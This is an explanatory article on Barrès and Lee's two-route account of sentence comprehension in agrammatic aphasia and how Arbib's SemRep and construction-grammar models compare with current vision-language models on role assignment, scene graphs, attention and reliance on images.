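People with agrammatic aphasia often have trouble understanding grammar as well as producing it. In 1976, Alfonso Caramazza and Edgar Zurif asked patients to match sentences to pictures. The patients did as well as healthy people on "the lion is chasing the fat tiger", but were guessing on "the tiger that the lion is chasing is fat". The grammar of "the apple that the boy is eating is red" is just as complicated, but they did well on it because they could tell from the words alone that the boy was eating the apple.

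Barrès and Lee used this contrast to extend Template Construction Grammar to comprehension. They proposed that each word a listener hears feeds two parallel routes. The grammatical route matches words and endings to constructions to determine who did what. The world-knowledge route leaves out grammatical words such as "by" and connects the content words in the most plausible way. Both routes add to the same SemRep, where their interpretations reinforce or weaken each other.

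For "The officer is chased by the thief in blue", the world-knowledge route favours the more plausible reading, in which the officer chases the thief. The grammatical route uses the passive form to identify the thief as the chaser. In a healthy listener, the grammatical route usually has more weight, so the listener understands the sentence correctly. If brain damage weakens that route, the listener may adopt the plausible but incorrect reading.

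The two routes use different kinds of meaning. Barrès and Lee call knowledge of the world "heavy semantics" because it includes everything a person has learned about objects, people and actions. "Light semantics" is the small part of meaning that determines whether a word fits a construction. For example, English speakers say "Sam spilled beer on his pants" but not "Sam spilled his pants with beer". David Kemmerer found that brain damage can affect one kind of meaning without the other. One patient had trouble telling apart verbs such as "spill", "pour" and "sprinkle" but could still judge which sentences they fitted, while two other patients had the opposite problem.

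The main evidence Barrès and Lee wanted to explain came from a review by Rita Berndt and colleagues (1996). It covered 64 sets of results from 42 patients, who had matched pictures to active and passive sentences in which either participant could plausibly be the agent. The results formed three groups of roughly equal size. In one, patients understood both kinds of sentence better than chance, in another only the actives, and in the third neither. Barrès and Lee acknowledge a debate about whether the selection of patients contributed to this variety.

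These results are a problem for Yosef Grodzinsky's trace-deletion hypothesis. It holds that a passive moves a phrase from its original position and leaves a grammatical trace there, which patients can no longer process. The hypothesis explains why some patients have trouble only with passives, but not why others also fail on actives.

Barrès and Lee suggested that the damage affects actives and passives equally, and that world knowledge then helps with only one of them. Listeners tend to assume that the first person or animal mentioned is the agent. This helps them understand "the tiger chases the cheetah" but works against them with "the cheetah is chased by the tiger". With mild damage to the grammatical route, listeners would still understand both kinds of sentence better than chance, while with damage to both routes they would be guessing at both.

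This explanation predicts that patients who usually understand actives will do worse on "the ball hit the bat", because listeners do not expect a ball to be an agent. If the patients' only difficulty were in processing passives, there would be no reason to expect this.

At this stage the two-route explanation was a conceptual proposal, illustrated with worked examples. Barrès and Arbib presented a running model the same year, and Barrès's 2017 thesis describes simulations in which SALVIA interpreted "the lion chases the tiger" and "the tiger is chased by the lion". Barrès varied the weight of the grammatical route relative to world knowledge. When grammar dominated, SALVIA interpreted both sentences correctly. At intermediate weights it interpreted the active correctly but not the passive, although it gave the two constructions equal preference. The proposed mechanism can therefore produce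 the most puzzling of the three patterns without any damage specific to passives.

The third pattern matched less well. When world knowledge dominated, the program got both sentences wrong every time, whereas the patients guessed and were right about half the time. Barrès attributed the mismatch to the timing of the rule that animate things tend to be agents, and reported that many other settings gave 50% correct. In the failed active sentence, the rule had made the second animal the agent, whereas the 2013 explanation relied on a preference for the first-mentioned animal.

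Barrès and Lee had proposed two kinds of damage, a weaker connection between grammar and the SemRep and a reduced working memory for grammar. Barrès simulated only the first. The link between comprehension and vision was also unfinished, although Barrès reported that the model could partly handle sentence-picture matching when the picture was very simple. In the simulations of the three patterns, the program worked out who was chasing whom from the sentence alone, whereas the patients also had to compare the sentence with a picture.

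## How the models compare with AI systems that describe images

Vision-language models, AI systems trained on images and text, describe ordinary photographs in fluent sentences. The programs from Arbib's group could not do this, because researchers had to prepare each scene for them. The newer systems have neither a SemRep nor a hand-written grammar. Their success is evidence about whether describing a scene requires an explicit graph such as a SemRep, but it can't establish whether people use one.

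### From pixels to a sentence

A typical system first resizes the image to fit a limit on the number of pixels. An image encoder then turns the image into a grid of visual tokens, each a long list of numbers called a vector. In one of the models examined in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026), a token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels. Another component converts these vectors into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of a question. The language model estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, adds one to the text and repeats the process.

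The language model combines information through attention heads, which determine how heavily it draws on each token. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) reports 1,152 of them in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. This attention differs from the shifting gaze in Itti and Arbib's model because the whole image is available from the start and the heads only weight its parts.

| Step | Arbib's approach | Vision-language model |
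|---|---|---|
| Taking in the scene | Attention selects a few places in turn | The encoder processes the whole image |
| Representing it | A graph that people can read | Learned vectors without labels |
| Forming a sentence | Constructions compete to cover the graph | The model predicts the text piece by piece |
| Acquiring knowledge | Researchers write the constructions and the scene | Training adjusts the model to fit examples |

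A vision-language model learns both recognition and grammar from data, so it can handle scenes that nobody prepared for it. But it contains no label such as "agent: woman" that a researcher could look up.

### Who does what to whom

Earlier systems often failed to tell "the woman hits the man" from "the man hits the woman". The 2022 benchmark Winoground tests this with groups of two images and two captions, where both captions contain the same words in a different order. People matched 85.5% of the groups correctly. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) lists 58.75% as the best earlier result for an AI system, achieved by GPT-4V with elaborate prompting. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that CLIP, an older model that only scores how well a caption fits an image, got 8.75%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

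Newer models do much better on simple scenes. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) paired 192 generated images with sentences in six languages. In each image, a person in red does something to a person in blue, or the reverse. Some sentences named the agent first and others named the patient first, as in "Blue is pushed by red". Each model had to identify the agent in the image, identify the agent in the sentence, and judge whether the two matched.

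All eight open models in the main test identified the agent in more than 91% of the images. Nearly all the errors involved chasing, which is hard to judge from a still image. The largest Qwen3 model tested, Qwen3-VL-32B, was almost perfect on all three tasks. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B interpreted only 16.7% of the English passives correctly when given just the sentence, but did much better when also given the image. A tendency to treat the first person mentioned as the agent would produce this error. Barrès and Lee proposed the same tendency to explain why some people with aphasia misunderstand passives, but the model's errors may have a different cause.

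In tests with Japanese sentences that named the patient first, another model, InternVL3.5-8B, identified the agent in 99.4% of the images and all of the sentences. But it correctly judged whether the image and sentence matched in only 54.5% of the pairs, mainly because it was biased towards answering "yes". It accepted 90.3% of the mismatched pairs. When Abtahi and Maksud adjusted how much evidence a "yes" required, accuracy rose to 87.8%. Most of the apparent confusion about roles therefore came from how the model turned its evidence into an answer.

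The task is harder when the correct answer is implausible. In *Seeing vs. Believing*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 400 images of unlikely events, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger, and offered both the correct description and one with the roles reversed.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 94.8% |
| Four commercial models, from GPT-5.4 to Grok-4.3 | 80.5–89.3% |
| Small open models that reason before answering | 54.5–68.3% |
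| Small open models that answer at once | 32.8–47.5% |

The best current models can thus usually match participants to their roles without an explicit graph, even when those roles are unexpected, but small models are unreliable. Abtahi and Maksud also report generally high scores for the later GPT-5.6 models, with some variation between languages.

### Adding a scene graph

AI researchers use the term scene graph for a network of objects and relations much like a SemRep. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such graphs help a model remember what a simulated agent saw while walking through a house. The model used a text version of the graph to answer 800 multiple-choice questions, without seeing the rooms again.

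With no memory at all, it answered 64.8% correctly, because many questions were easy to guess. Graphs from a vision-language model raised this to 71.4%, and improved versions raised it to 75.9%. A perfect graph, taken from the simulator's records, raised it to 83.4%. This condition is the closest to Lee's experiments, where the program also received a correct graph. The difference between 75.9% and 83.4% comes from having to build the graph from images.

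The original graphs contained only 24.1% of the visible object types and also added things that were not there. Of the wrongly included objects, 57% were of types that appeared nowhere in the episode. Pandey and colleagues could make the graphs more accurate overall by removing doubtful objects, but this also removed some that the questions depended on.

On real video, adding a graph lowered the score of another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 47.3% with the video frames alone to 44.0%. A graph of a different scene gave almost the same score, 43.8%, so the extra text itself may have caused the drop. The experiment used a simpler version of the graph-building method and only one answering model, which limits how far the result generalises.

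Training a model to reason in the form of a scene graph has produced modest gains. *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) compares versions of a small model on V*, a test of fine visual detail. The version trained on answers alone scored 79.1%. Adding only descriptions of objects made little difference, giving 79.9%, while the full format with objects, locations and depth gave 83.2%.

Researchers can also train models to invent less when they write a graph. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026) describes a training method that penalises false objects and relations, which made the graphs more compact and closer to the correct ones. Commercial models without this training produced well-formed but substantially less accurate graphs. These results cover only the graphs, and a language model could still invent details when writing a description from an accurate graph.

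### What models look at and mention

Gandikota and Bau found a mechanism in Qwen3-VL-8B that works somewhat like gaze. They gave the model strips of six comic panels and identified 100 attention heads that followed whichever panel it was describing. When they made these heads attend to a chosen panel, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting 100 other heads did not have this effect. The experiment shows that attention influences words, whereas Lee's principle of verbal guidance holds that a missing word directs attention.

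Models also respond to a change of task, as the people in Yarbus's experiments did. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models which places they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find an object or to remember the scene. Zhang compared the answers with the fixations of people who had done similar tasks. The strictest test used scenes that did not contain the object. In those scenes, the places Qwen3-VL-32B chose for searching correlated at 0.45 with where people looked when searching, and at 0.19 with where they looked when viewing freely. But the order of the model's choices in the search task hardly matched the order of people's fixations. Itti and Arbib's account concerns both the locations and their order.

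Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the gaze of 49 people as they described photographs and compared it with attention in captioning models. The best of the four small models they trained matched people's gaze 89% as well as one person's gaze matched another's. It did better than Itti and Koch's salience program and about as well as two much larger models. But it spread its attention over nearly all of the image's 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Christian and colleagues suggest that such diffuse attention may match gaze well because it also covers places that people look at while exploring.

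A better test of what matters in a description is to remove an object from the scene and see how the description changes. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, edited single objects out of 307 photographs and collected over 16,000 descriptions from 227 people. For each scene, they identified the object whose removal changed the descriptions most. This object was the same for two groups of people in 73% of scenes. For nineteen vision-language models, it matched people's in only 57% to 65% of scenes.

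The AI models' descriptions depended more than people's on an object's size, closeness to the centre and low-level salience, and less on whether it was a person. Itti and Arbib's minimal subscene gives agents a central place, so in this respect it resembles human descriptions more closely than the AI models do. Asking a model to start with the most important object only partly corrects the difference. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) found that two recent models given such instructions and examples still matched people's ordering of objects less closely, on most measures, than a model trained for the task.

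AI models often correct a wrong answer about an image when they look again at part of it. Ge and colleagues studied 2,753 questions that three models got wrong at first but right after zooming in on the relevant region. The models often already had the necessary detail but needed it spread over more tokens. Enlarging the relevant region using only the pixels the model had already received corrected 47% to 73% of the errors even when the first image had only a seventeenth of the original pixels. Enlarging a random region corrected 1% to 3%.

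Zooming also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Because Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region, the experiment is evidence that a second look helps, but not that the models can decide where to look.

### What the image contributes

A model can give a correct answer without using the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical or scientific, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. They could also describe and reason about pictures they had never received. These scores measure how much of a benchmark a model can answer from the question and general knowledge, but a model that can do this may still use an image when it has one.

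Images that contradict expectations provide a more direct test. Ling and colleagues asked models to caption images of unlikely scenes, then had commercial models answer questions about the scenes from the captions alone. When given the text used to generate the images, the commercial models answered about 98% of the questions correctly. With captions from small open models, they answered only 54% to 76% correctly, often because the captions had "corrected" the scene to something more plausible. With captions from the commercial models, they answered 78% to 84% correctly. Models answered more accurately when they reasoned first, but the reasoning sometimes led them to reject what the image showed as impossible.

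The bias seems to come partly from the language model inside the system. *CounterCount* (2026) reviews evidence that expectations learned from text can override what is visible. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that showing a model the normal image next to the altered one usually helped, but models still often missed the change in several domains.

Barrès's simulations of aphasia contain a similar conflict between world knowledge and grammar. VISIONS also relied on expectations but tested them against the image. This problem could not arise when Lee's program described a scene, because its input was correct by design.

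### Construction grammar on artificial scenes

Some researchers still build explicit systems. Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls (2019), in *Computational construction grammar for visual question answering*, used Fluid Construction Grammar, one of TCG's rivals. Their grammar turns a question such as "What size is the red sphere?" into a series of steps: find the spheres, keep the red ones, check that only one remains, and report its size. It correctly analysed every question in CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes containing spheres, cubes and cylinders.

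That 100% covers only understanding the questions, not seeing the objects. *Construction grammar and procedural semantics for human-interpretable grounded language processing* (De Vos, Nevens and colleagues, 2024) connected the grammar to concepts that a program had learned by playing naming games, such as associating "cube" with six sides and eight corners. The combined system answered 96% of questions correctly on a variation of CLEVR, and a person can inspect every step.

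Both scores come from computer-generated questions about artificial scenes with a few kinds of object. The scenes contain no actions, so they do not test whether a system can identify who is doing what to whom. Nevens and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks had virtually solved the language part of CLEVR before 2019. The grammar's advantages are that people can read and extend it and that it needs no annotated training data.

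### Whether the graph is necessary

The success of vision-language models counts against the idea that describing a scene requires an explicit graph. Qwen3-VL-32B matches entities to their roles almost perfectly in simple images without one, and Pandey and colleagues found that adding a graph lowered accuracy on real video.

A system without an explicit graph may still contain structure. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that vision-language models learn internal position markers, which tie features such as colour and shape to the right object. Some attention heads find an object's marker, and others use it to retrieve the object's features. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces such position signals mainly to the image encoder, and reports that amplifying them corrected binding errors in natural images. SemRep also links each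 object to a region of the scene, so these models have learned part of what SemRep does. However, the findings concern objects and their features or positions, not a full graph of agents and actions.

Readable intermediate steps can still help people check a system. When Abtahi and Maksud took InternVL3.5-8B's separate answers about the image and the sentence and compared them outside the model, accuracy on the Japanese sentences rose from 54.5% to 99.4%. Asking a model to go through the same steps within a single prompt did not reliably help, and it reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on one set of Japanese sentences from 62.5% to 54.2%.

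The steps a model shows must also be the ones that produce its answer. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) points out that zooming in on part of an image reveals the basis of an answer only if the model uses the enlarged region. It cites findings that most of the improvement from training models to use such tools comes from better general ability, not from the images the tools return. Lee's program does not raise this doubt, because it computes the sentence from the graph.

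### Influence or resemblance

In 2008 Arbib and Lee complained that "distressingly little work" had addressed general scene analysis since VISIONS. AI researchers have since made great progress on it, mostly by training neural networks rather than by extending schema programs. Arbib does not appear to have commented in print on vision-language models.

SemRep anticipated some of the questions researchers now ask about AI systems that describe images, especially how to represent roles and how a task guides attention. But the recent studies came to these questions in other ways. Abtahi and Maksud, Ling and colleagues, and Christian and colleagues do not cite Arbib. Ling and colleagues chose the actions for their study using VerbNet, a database of English verbs, and Abtahi and Maksud relate their definition of agent and patient to PropBank, a collection of sentences labeled with such roles.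 Zhang starts from Yarbus's experiments, as Itti and Arbib did.

The clearest direct link to current AI is through Itti, whose salience program Christian and colleagues used as a baseline. That program predates the work on SemRep. SemRep and TCG themselves resemble current AI systems but have not been shown to have influenced them.
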